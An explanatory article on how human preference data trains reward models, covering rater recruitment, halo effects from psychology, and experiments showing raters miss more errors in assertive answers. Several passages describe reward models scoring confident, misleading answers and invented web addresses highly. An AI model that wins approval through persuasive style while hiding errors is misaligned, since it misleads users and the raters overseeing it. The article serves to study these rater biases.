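# Halo effects and rater expertise in the human preference data used to train reward models

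## How do people's preferences become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an assistant model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. The model has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it also tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including falsehoods and abuse, whether or not that helps anyone. Developers therefore ask people, called raters, which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and then train the assistant model to write answers that score well.

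Developers collect human judgements because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

For example, a rater reads two answers to a prompt asking how the US presidential election works and picks one. The first is an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to search the web. The second offers help, cites a government website and explains the Electoral College at some length, but it wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes to win.

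The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer then become one entry in the dataset, which leaves out most of the rater's other judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in which raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The reward model learned only from these rankings, split into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). In Anthropic's project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters could show how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers left out the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. In both projects, "chosen" means only better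 than the alternative on offer, and both answers in a pair can be wrong, as Lambert points out.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number instead of words. Call the numbers for two answers r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians use for all kinds of paired contests, turns them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

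If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected).

Suppose that 75% of raters prefer A. The average loss is then −0.75 ln P − 0.25 ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P = 0.75. At that value, the formula gives exp(r_A − r_B) = 3, so the fitted reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% majority would give a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged zero.

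Developers rarely collect many judgments on the same pair of answers. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, to limit cost. A preference rate such as 75% therefore has to come from many similar pairs, and the reward model learns whichever features of an answer correlate with being chosen. If answers that name a website beat otherwise similar answers three times in four, the model learns to add about 1.10 to an answer's reward for naming a website, whether or not the website exists.

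A reward model learns which response raters chose but not why, because the formula doesn't include their reasons. The fitted gap is 1.10 whether three quarters of the raters checked the facts and found A correct, three quarters liked its tone, or every rater was torn and chose A three times in four.

In the last step the assistant model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part unless the developers collect a fresh round of comparisons. To stop the assistant model drifting into text unlike anything the raters saw, developers usually subtract a penalty. The quantity to maximise becomes

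score − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability of the answer under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the model as it was before this step, and β sets how much drift costs (0.02 for InstructGPT). The penalty matters because a reward model is most reliable close to its own data. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted raters' choices at very nearly the rate the formula gives, but they also found significant failures once training pushed scores much higher. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, do without a separate reward model. They still train on the same kind of human judgement, as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes.

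The two election answers are a real test item, which Anthropic researchers wrote to check their reward models. The models gave the inaccurate answer a much higher score. The largest reward model scored the intended answer higher on 86% of the whole test set, but in each of its three most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because people wrote these answers, while the reward model had trained only on machine-written ones. The item therefore does not prove that raters would have chosen wrongly. However, the same raters often chose answers containing web addresses that did not work, although they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful.

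### Shared bias and random noise

Random noise is error that varies from rater to rater or from one occasion to the next. For example, a rater might misclick, read an answer while tired, or guess between two close answers. Averaging reduces this noise because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction, such as trusting a web address that none of them opened. Averaging their ratings does not remove it, because each additional rater is likely to repeat the mistake.

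Adding raters makes a majority vote more reliable when their errors are random, but less reliable when most of them share a bias. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of picking the worse answer, a majority vote of five raters is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote of 25 less than 2% of the time. If the worse answer has a feature that misleads 70% of raters, a vote of five is wrong about 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 more than 98% of the time. Much the same holds for a reward model. Noise shrinks the gap between the two answers' fitted scores but leaves the better answer ahead, while a shared bias can give the worse answer the higher score. More data of the same kind then makes that score more precise without correcting it.

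An early OpenAI project had a similar problem when it asked raters to pick the best of several texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a rater and a researcher made the same choice in only 38% of cases for summaries and 44% for a task about the sentiment of a text. Noise could explain some of the disagreement, but the raters also had a systematic preference for summaries that copied sentences from the original. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resulting model wrote summaries that raters judged good but researchers judged fairly poor. Calling this an error assumes that the researchers' standard is the right one, and Coyne argues that whether it is depends on what the raters are there for.

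### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Screened contractors are freelancers whom a developer hires after they pass a test, often through the marketplace Upwork or a data company such as Scale AI. Ordinary users rate answers when they press a thumbs-up button in a product or choose between two answers on Arena, a public site for comparing models. People in all three groups are normally lay raters, meaning that they have no professional knowledge of the question's subject. A domain expert has a relevant degree, licence or work experience. Whether a rater is an expert depends on the question, so a cardiologist who rates an answer about contract law is a lay rater.

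After the trouble with summaries, OpenAI began to train its raters. Stiennon and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions, and kept checking their choices. The raters then agreed with researchers slightly more often (77%) than the researchers agreed with each other (73%), although the margins of error overlap.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after screening candidates for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers did the flagging and ranking tasks too, and looked for candidates who agreed with them roughly 75% of the time and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7. None of the listed criteria tested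 knowledge of medicine, law or programming, though the researchers generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. They also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data.

The contractors chosen by screening agreed with one another less often than a separate group from the same suppliers who had taken no screening test (72.6% of the time, against 77.3%). The test had selected for agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, rather than for agreement among the contractors.

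Anthropic's 2022 project largely did without such a filter. Bai and colleagues invited US workers on Mechanical Turk, picked out the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and spot-checked their writing and the variety of their conversations. They later hired people through Upwork with similarly light vetting. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. Raters and researchers were afterwards found to agree about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

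That figure is not directly comparable with the 77% for summaries, because the Anthropic raters judged open-ended conversations and the researchers suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was poor. They also had a decent reason to distrust agreement as a filter. When raters reviewed each other's work, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so a strict cutoff could have removed them. The researchers relied instead on varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd", which is a reasonable way to handle random noise but does little about biases that raters share.

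The two projects also differed in who wrote the prompts. Anthropic's raters wrote their own, so they knew what they wanted but might well not have understood the subject they were asking about. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged prompts from OpenAI's customers and had to infer what the customer meant.

By 2026 the work had become more professional. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, usually through data companies. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. The paper's own public dataset draws partly on raters with relevant degrees or work experience. For the latest models, it is not public how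 much of the preference data comes from people and how much from other AI models.

### Three meanings of "expert"

Writers on preference data use "expert" for at least three different things, and a rater can have any one of them without the others.

Knowledge of the subject lets a rater see that a drug dose is wrong or that a piece of code will fail, and it is the only one of the three that makes someone a domain expert.

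A trained rater knows the guidelines and applies them consistently, for instance when choosing between a friendly answer and a more accurate one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes developers who keep only those raters who agree closely with "experts". In the InstructGPT project, these experts were the researchers, who had authority because they had designed the task. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly calls the best-performing raters "super raters", for example those who agree most with researchers. A super rater who knows nothing about pharmacology may apply the guidelines better than a pharmacologist who is new to the project.

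In its loosest sense, expertise means general education. According to the same survey, raters should have a suitable level of schooling and excellent English. Early projects met that standard fairly well. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a questionnaire, 17 had a university degree and seven of those had a master's, though none had a doctorate. Among 28 of Anthropic's regular raters, 20 had at least a college degree. Neither set of figures includes the subjects of the degrees, so we can't tell from them how many raters were domain experts on any of the questions they judged.

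The "Master" qualification held by Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers is Amazon's classification of workers on its platform and doesn't fit under any of these headings. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) recruited 564 people with this qualification, and about 10% had postgraduate training.

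## What is a halo effect, and how can it be detected in ratings?

A halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one striking quality, on the judgement of other qualities. For example, a rater can judge a clear, well-organised answer to be accurate before checking any of its facts. If the same feature impresses most raters, they share the bias, and collecting more ratings does not remove it. Psychologists first described halo effects in ratings of soldiers, teachers and employees, and researchers who study ratings of AI answers have adopted several of their methods.

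### Thorndike's army ratings

Superiors in the US Army rated their officers under a plan by Walter Dill Scott. They gave separate ratings for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, and the instructions told them very firmly to judge each quality independently of the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920), who gave the halo effect its name, found that the ratings went together anyway. Among 137 cadets, the rating for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no straight-line relation, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion.)

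Other ratings showed the same pattern. Across eight raters, the correlation between an officer's flying skill and his overall rating averaged 0.67, although Thorndike had expected 0.25 at most. In ratings of teachers, voice quality correlated with general merit at 0.63. Thorndike thought that raters see a person as generally rather good or rather inferior, and that this feeling influences how they rate each separate quality.

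Thorndike was not the first to notice the halo effect. In their 1980 review, Saal, Downey and Lahey mention earlier work by Wells in 1909 and Webb in 1915. But Thorndike's version soon reached personnel departments. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, lists the absence of a halo effect among its criteria for comparing rating methods, and treats high correlations between unrelated abilities as a sign that the judges have discriminated poorly.

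This approach works only if somebody knows that the abilities are unrelated. Thorndike's 0.25 was an expectation, and if good pilots also tended to be good officers in other ways, a careful rater could have produced the 0.67 without any halo effect.

### True and illusory halo

Ratings of two qualities can correlate because the qualities themselves go together. Someone who understands a subject well is often both more accurate about it and easier to follow. Psychologists call this part of the correlation "true halo", and they call the part that the rater adds "illusory halo".

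Suppose that accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 across a large set of answers (variance is a measure of how widely values spread), and that they correlate at 0.30. A rater perceives both qualities correctly, but adds the same overall impression of the answer to each rating. This impression also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to accuracy or clarity. Because the impression pushes both ratings in the same direction, their covariance rises from 0.30 to 1.30. The variance of each rating rises from 1 to 2. The correlation between the ratings is therefore

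1.30 / 2 = 0.65

Another rater, who adds no impression at all, would produce the same correlation from a set of answers in which accuracy and clarity truly correlate at 0.65. More generally, if the true correlation is r and the impression has variance h, the ratings correlate at (r + h) / (1 + h), and many combinations of r and h give the same result:

| True correlation | Variance of the added impression | Correlation between the ratings |
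|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.86 | 0.65 |

Correlated ratings alone are therefore not enough to show a halo effect. Under this simple model, Thorndike's figures of 0.25 and 0.67 imply an impression with a variance of about 1.27, but that estimate is only as reliable as his guess of 0.25.

Averaging ratings from several raters reduces the halo effect if their impressions differ. With five raters whose impressions are independent, the variance of the average impression falls to 0.2, and the correlation between the average ratings falls from 0.65 to 0.50 / 1.20, or about 0.42. If the neat headings give all five raters the same impression, the correlation stays at 0.65.

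Preference data that records only choices has no separate ratings of accuracy and clarity to correlate. A halo effect may still have influenced the choice, for instance if a clear layout made a wrong answer look right. A rater can reasonably prefer an answer because it is clear, and this is a halo effect only if the clarity also makes the answer seem more accurate.

### The warm and the cold lecturer

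Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlational studies could not show that the effect existed, because the rated qualities may truly go together or raters may have different tastes. They imagined a college football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama major who likes wit and finds a lean, ascetic look attractive. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both students will give correlated ratings of likeability and looks, even though neither judgement has influenced the other.

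Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment with 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan. They told the students that the study was about whether ratings based on a short video resembled those of students who had taken a whole course with the teacher. Half watched a seven-minute interview in which a Belgian lecturer with a fairly pronounced accent came across as warm and enthusiastic. The other half watched him answer the same questions in a cold and distrustful way. He said in the warm interview that he found class discussion stimulating, and in the cold one that he allowed little of it because he wouldn't be the professor if he didn't know more than the students.

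The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

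He might simply have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, the researchers showed both videos without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent videos could not test his accent, which he may have softened when playing the warm role, so the results for appearance and mannerisms are the better evidence.

The researchers asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said all three had made them like him less. Roughly the reverse had happened, since disliking him had lowered their ratings of all three. A developer therefore can't find out whether headings influence raters' judgements of accuracy just by asking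 the raters.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished this result from two weaker kinds of halo effect, in which a person uses an overall impression to guess at unknown qualities or to interpret ambiguous information. The Michigan students could fully see the lecturer's appearance, so they had no need to guess. A lay rater who can't tell whether a drug dose is correct has to guess, perhaps from the answer's tone. A pharmacist doesn't need to guess, but the Michigan results suggest that an overall impression could still affect the pharmacist's judgement.

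The students were rating how much a man's accent appealed to them, which has no correct value, so the experiment shows that one judgement influenced another but doesn't measure how wrong anybody was. An earlier study by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, is closer to rating AI answers. Male students read a whole essay and gave it substantially higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was largest when the essay was relatively poor.

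Other researchers later tried the lecturer experiment with labels. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were led to believe that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, and as more humorous and less formal. The subject he supposedly taught, physical education for half of the students and social psychology for the rest, made no difference to the ratings. So not every favourable or unfavourable fact about a source produces a halo effect, and researchers have to test each one.

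### Does a halo effect always make ratings less accurate?

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that halo makes ratings less accurate. Later papers usually cite William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, for this view. *Examination and Measurement of Halo Via Curvilinear Regression* (Palmer, Feldman and Thomas, 2009) cites it for the assumption that halo and accuracy have a linear relation, so that each increase in halo goes with a similar loss of accuracy.

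But a rater who lets one quality influence the rating of another can sometimes be more accurate as a result. Suppose a rater can see how clear each of the answers above is but can't check its accuracy, and that accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.30. If the rater gives every answer the average score for accuracy, the mean squared error is 1. If the rater instead estimates accuracy as 0.30 times clarity, the error falls to 1 − 0.30², or 0.91. The ratings of accuracy and clarity now correlate perfectly, far above the true 0.30, even though the accuracy ratings are slightly better than before. The same habit makes ratings less accurate when the cue is misleading, for instance when a model writes equally clearly whether or not it is right.

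This possibility also complicates attempts to remove halo from ratings statistically. Landy and colleagues suggested in 1980 that employers could get purer measures of each quality by subtracting the influence of a general impression. According to the Center for Effective Organizations, Nathan and Tippins later investigated that claim. An overall impression usually contains some real information about the employee, so subtracting it removes that information along with the error.

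However, there is little evidence that halo helps. In *Is halo helpful?*, Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003) randomly assigned 160 people to a condition that encouraged a halo effect or to a control condition. The participants watched videos of people at work and rated the workers' performance 24 hours later. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference. Goffin and colleagues suggest that any benefit may be limited to halo effects that arise naturally. Their experiment also did not find the harm that the older view predicts.

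Palmer and colleagues found that ratings were less accurate when the correlations between them were either too high or too low, a curved relation that Fisicaro had proposed in 1988. A rater who tries hard to judge qualities separately may treat accuracy and clarity as unrelated when they are actually correlated.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds showed raters sets of videos that varied widely in how strongly different aspects of performance were correlated. The correlations in the ratings varied only slightly in response, and they differed reliably only when the sets of videos differed extremely. Raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. Several studies of this type found "negative halo", meaning that the ratings were less strongly correlated than the true qualities.

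Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe offered an explanation in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (1990). Raters make random errors too, and these weaken correlations. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.65, that the rater adds an impression with a variance of 0.5, and that each rating also contains random noise with a variance of 1. The ratings then correlate at

(0.65 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.46

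Comparing 0.46 with 0.65 seems to show that this rater separated the qualities too sharply, even though the rater added a sizeable halo. Lance and his co-authors reanalysed data from two earlier studies, including Murphy and Reynolds's, and the results supported this account. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, later found no relation between the size of the true correlations and the size of the error that raters added. If so, an analyst can't estimate the illusory part from how closely the qualities correlate.

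Balzer and Sulsky's review, *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992), found that researchers had no agreed definition of halo and that measures of halo were not related to the accuracy of ratings. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt went further in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), arguing that every major element of the traditional view was wrong or problematic, including the claims that halo error is common and always harmful. They objected to how halo was defined and measured, asked applied researchers to stop using halo indices as an outcome measure, and called for research that could tell actual halo errors from apparent ones.

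There is also little reason to think that screening out raters prone to halo effects would solve the problem. *Is halo error a property of the rater* reports that a rater's halo error was moderately stable when the rater judged the same people in the same recorded scenes. In a field study of ratings of teachers, it was hardly stable when the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester changed. A rater who passes a screening test on one set of answers may well show a strong halo effect on the next.

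### How can researchers separate the two?

The simplest way to detect a halo effect is a controlled edit, which changes one cue in an answer and leaves the content alone. (A cue is an observable feature, such as length, headings or confident wording, from which a rater infers quality.) A researcher might take an answer about the side effects of a medicine, make a second version with the same sentences under headings, and show each rater one version at random. If the raters who see the headings rate the answer as more accurate, the headings caused the difference, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

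Such pairs must be written carefully to avoid accidental differences between the two versions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used similar pairs to test language models instead of people. To test whether an irrelevant number affects a decision, for example, both versions ask a manager what percentage of a resource to allocate, but one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The researchers had a language model write the details of each scenario once, then copied them into both versions. They checked 300 of their 30,000 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could have affected the logic of the test.

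Some cues are hard to edit without changing the content. "This drug causes headaches" is more confident than "this drug may cause headaches", but it also makes a different claim, and a rater who scores them differently may be reacting to that. A safer edit would change a phrase that carries no information about the drug, such as an opening remark about how well established the answer is. Even then, the result applies only to that edit, those raters and those questions. It doesn't show how often the cue appears in real preference data or whether it correlates with accuracy there. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, confidence is a valid clue for raters to use, but the experiment removes that connection by changing the confidence while keeping the content the same.

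Another method is to have one group of raters judge only the accuracy of each answer and another group judge only its clarity, so that no rater's private impression affects both ratings. In the earlier example, if each group had one rater, with an independent impression of variance 1, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.30 / 2, or 0.15. This is below the true correlation because the private impressions now act as random noise. With 25 raters in each group, the average ratings would correlate at about 0.29, close to the true 0.30.

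The method fails if the raters share an impression. When everyone in both groups likes the same headings, the correlation rises back towards 0.65, even though each rater has judged only one quality. This is a serious weakness for AI answers, because all raters can see the suspected cues. A researcher can partly solve this by hiding the cue, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they turned off the sound. Raters who judge accuracy could receive a plain list of the claims in each answer, so that they might still misjudge the claims but would not be swayed by the answer's layout or tone.

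For questions with a known answer, researchers can compare the ratings with checked facts. Someone counts the errors in each answer, ideally without seeing its formatting, and the researcher checks whether clear answers get higher accuracy ratings than unclear answers with as many errors of the same seriousness. This gives a direct estimate of the true correlation between clarity and accuracy, which Thorndike had to guess. It can also show how far wrong the ratings are. Hosking and colleagues (2024), for example, found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. But if the researcher compares existing answers without editing them, the clear ones may differ from the unclear ones in other ways that affect the ratings. And many of the questions people ask an assistant model, such as how to word a letter of condolence, have no answer key. For those, researchers often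 use expert ratings instead, which can have halo effects of their own.

### Policy capturing and the lens model

Researchers can also look for the influence of cues in ratings that already exist. In policy capturing, an analyst measures several cues in each answer and uses a regression to estimate how much the rating changes with each cue when the others stay the same:

rating = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × headings + b₃ × confident wording + error

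The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ describe the rater's "policy", whether or not the rater is aware of it. The constant a takes a separate value for each combination of rater and prompt, so the regression only compares scores that the same rater gave to different answers to the same prompt. If a were the same for all raters and prompts, generous raters and easy prompts would distort the weights.

For example, one rater gives four answers to a prompt 80, 70, 50 and 40 points, and the answers are 300, 200, 200 and 100 words long. The best-fitting line rises by 20 points per 100 words. A harsher rater gives two answers to a different prompt 40 and 20 points, and these are 400 and 300 words long, so the line again rises by 20 points per 100 words. If the analyst fitted one line to all six scores, with the same constant for both raters, it would fall by about 2 points per 100 words, because the harsher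 rater happened to see longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used comparisons within one conversation for this reason when they reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1,396 people.

Policy capturing is based on the lens model, which Chen and colleagues trace to work by Hammond in 1955. In this model, a judge can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. The model separates how closely each cue is related to the actual quality from how much weight the judge gives it. A judge can give a lot of weight to a cue that has very little connection with the quality, or little weight to one that is closely related to it.

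Policy capturing estimates how features of an answer, such as its length, relate to a judge's ratings, but not how they relate to the answer's actual quality. If accuracy ratings rise by 20 points for every 100 words, this could be a halo effect of length, or longer answers could contain fewer mistakes. An analyst who has fact-checked the answers can also estimate how actual accuracy changes with length. If it rises by only 5 points per 100 words on the same scale, the raters give length about four times as much weight as they should when judging accuracy.

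Long answers also usually have more headings and more citations, and a regression can't reliably divide the credit between cues that rarely appear apart. If the analyst hasn't measured something, such as the quality of the examples, its effect may be included in the weight of a cue correlated with it. Weights for individual raters need a lot of data, and Chen and colleagues could estimate them only poorly from the six or so conversations that a typical PRISM participant held. Controlled edits avoid the problems of correlated cues and unmeasured qualities, but policy capturing uses the answers that raters really see, so it makes sense to use policy capturing to find cues that may matter and controlled edits to test whether they do.

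Asking raters for their weights is no substitute for estimating them from their judgements. Chen and colleagues cite studies going back to 1971 in which the weights people reported only partly matched the weights in their judgements. They add that a mismatch doesn't always mean a lack of self-knowledge. A rater who says they value "factual" answers may be thinking of a general impression of factuality, while the analyst has measured something more specific, such as how many numbers the text contains.

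A reward model does something similar to policy capturing on a very large scale, except that it finds the features itself and they are unlabeled. It has the same limitation, because the choices it learns from reflect only the judge's side of the lens and include no independent measure of the quality being judged.

### Are raters more lenient or less discerning?

Suppose an experiment finds that confident wording makes raters accept more false answers. The raters may have become worse at telling true answers from false ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities using H, the share of true answers that raters accept, and F, the share of false answers that they accept. Calculating H and F requires an answer key.

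The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of truth, which varies from answer to answer along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. True answers have a higher average than false ones, and the rater accepts every answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are then

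d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages for true and false answers, and it is 0 for a rater who can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold is, and a negative value means the rater leans towards accepting.

In the following invented example, raters judge true and false answers in a plain wording and in a confident one:

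| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (H) | 80% | 88% |
| False answers accepted (F) | 30% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | −0.52 |

For the plain wording, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52, which gives a d' of 1.37 when calculated from the unrounded values. When the wording becomes confident, sensitivity hardly changes but the criterion shifts a good deal, meaning that the raters become more lenient and only slightly less able to tell true answers from false ones. If they judged 200 true and 200 false answers in each wording, and the judgements were independent, the difference in d' would be 0.07 with a standard error of about 0.20, which is well within what chance could produce. The change in c would be 0.37 with a standard error of about 0.10.

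This leniency can lower or raise the raters' accuracy, depending on how many of the answers are true. If half are true, the share of correct judgements falls from 75% with plain wording to 71.5% with confident wording. If 90% are true, it rises from 79% to almost 85%, because the raters reject fewer true answers and there are few false ones to accept.

When raters compare two answers, a lower threshold would not matter if it applied to both equally, since the rater only has to pick the better one. But the figures in the table are just as consistent with confident wording making an answer seem truer, which would give a confident answer an advantage over a plain one. If a true and a false answer are both plain, the model predicts that raters will choose the true one about 83% of the time. If only the false answer is confident, this falls to about 75%. If two answers differ only in that one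 is worded confidently, the model predicts that raters will choose the confident one about 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that preference into a reward of about 0.4 for confident wording alone.

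## Does an answer's style change how accurate or useful raters think it is?

In most experiments, it does. Raters report fewer mistakes in assertive answers, and they trust long explanations more than short ones, even when the extra text doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The size of the effect is less clear, because some of the studies are small, most used models from 2023 or 2024, and one recent experiment found that extra detail made people more doubtful.

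### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early test in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added an instruction about style that the raters could not see. In four versions of this instruction, they told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; to be cautious, defensive and uncertain; to use technical language with long words; or to use the short words one would use with a child. With a baseline that had no style instruction, this produced 1,500 answers.

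One group of crowdworkers looked for specific errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the hesitant instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

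| Style instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the errors in every style except the hesitant one. The error rate they reported was less than a tenth of the researchers' figure for assertive answers and more than half of it for hesitant answers. They also reported the most errors in the hesitant answers, which had the fewest. Complex wording made little difference to how many factual errors they reported.

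The exact figures are uncertain because only 300 answers were checked, or about 60 for each of the five styles. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 hesitant ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters found errors in a smaller share of answers than the researchers did, by 22.3 percentage points for assertive answers and 5.4 for hesitant ones. The difference between these gaps is about 17 points, with a standard error of roughly 8, so assertiveness probably did hide errors from raters, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than that.

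The instructions also changed more than the tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which is how Hosking and colleagues explain these answers' lower error rate. Mistakes may also be easier to spot in a short text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids most of this problem by swapping only words such as "may" and "definitely". Hosking and colleagues also checked the facts themselves, and they put the word "expert" in quotation marks when describing their checks.

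Assertiveness seems to have affected more than judgements of fact. Raters marked 1.2% of the assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For complex answers, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Anyone can see repetition by reading the text, so a lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain why raters missed it. Similarly, students in the experiment with the Belgian lecturer could see his appearance but still judged it according to how much they liked him.

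### What overall scores miss

In the same paper, Hosking and colleagues also studied which errors lower an answer's overall score. Raters checked 900 answers for ten types of error, and other raters scored the same answers by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error reduced the score. Refusing a reasonable request reduced it most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt, reduced it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest.

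The paper concludes that a single preference score under-represents factual accuracy. Raters may not care much about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them, and the regression can't show which. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the people giving overall scores had no instructions to look anything up and earned £0.30 for each pair of answers. Even the error checkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance). If raters don't care about accuracy, a developer could tell them to give it more weight, but raters who don't notice mistakes need more time, better tools or more knowledge.

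The experiment also included a fairly direct test for a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than answers by the same model to the right prompt, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early on that the answer was bad and then expected it to contain other errors. Some may also have misunderstood the task, since a summary of one article can look false when it appears beside a different article.

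The researchers also report a priming effect. The error checkers gave each answer an overall score after going through the list of errors, and in almost every case their scores correlated more closely with the errors they had marked than did the scores of raters who never saw the list. The researchers infer that checking for particular errors makes raters give those errors more weight. This is plausible, but the checkers' scores were compared with their own error marks, while the other raters' scores were compared with someone else's. If a checker's impression of an answer influenced both the score and the marks, the same pattern would appear without priming. Comparing each group's overall scores with errors marked by independent raters would separate the two explanations.

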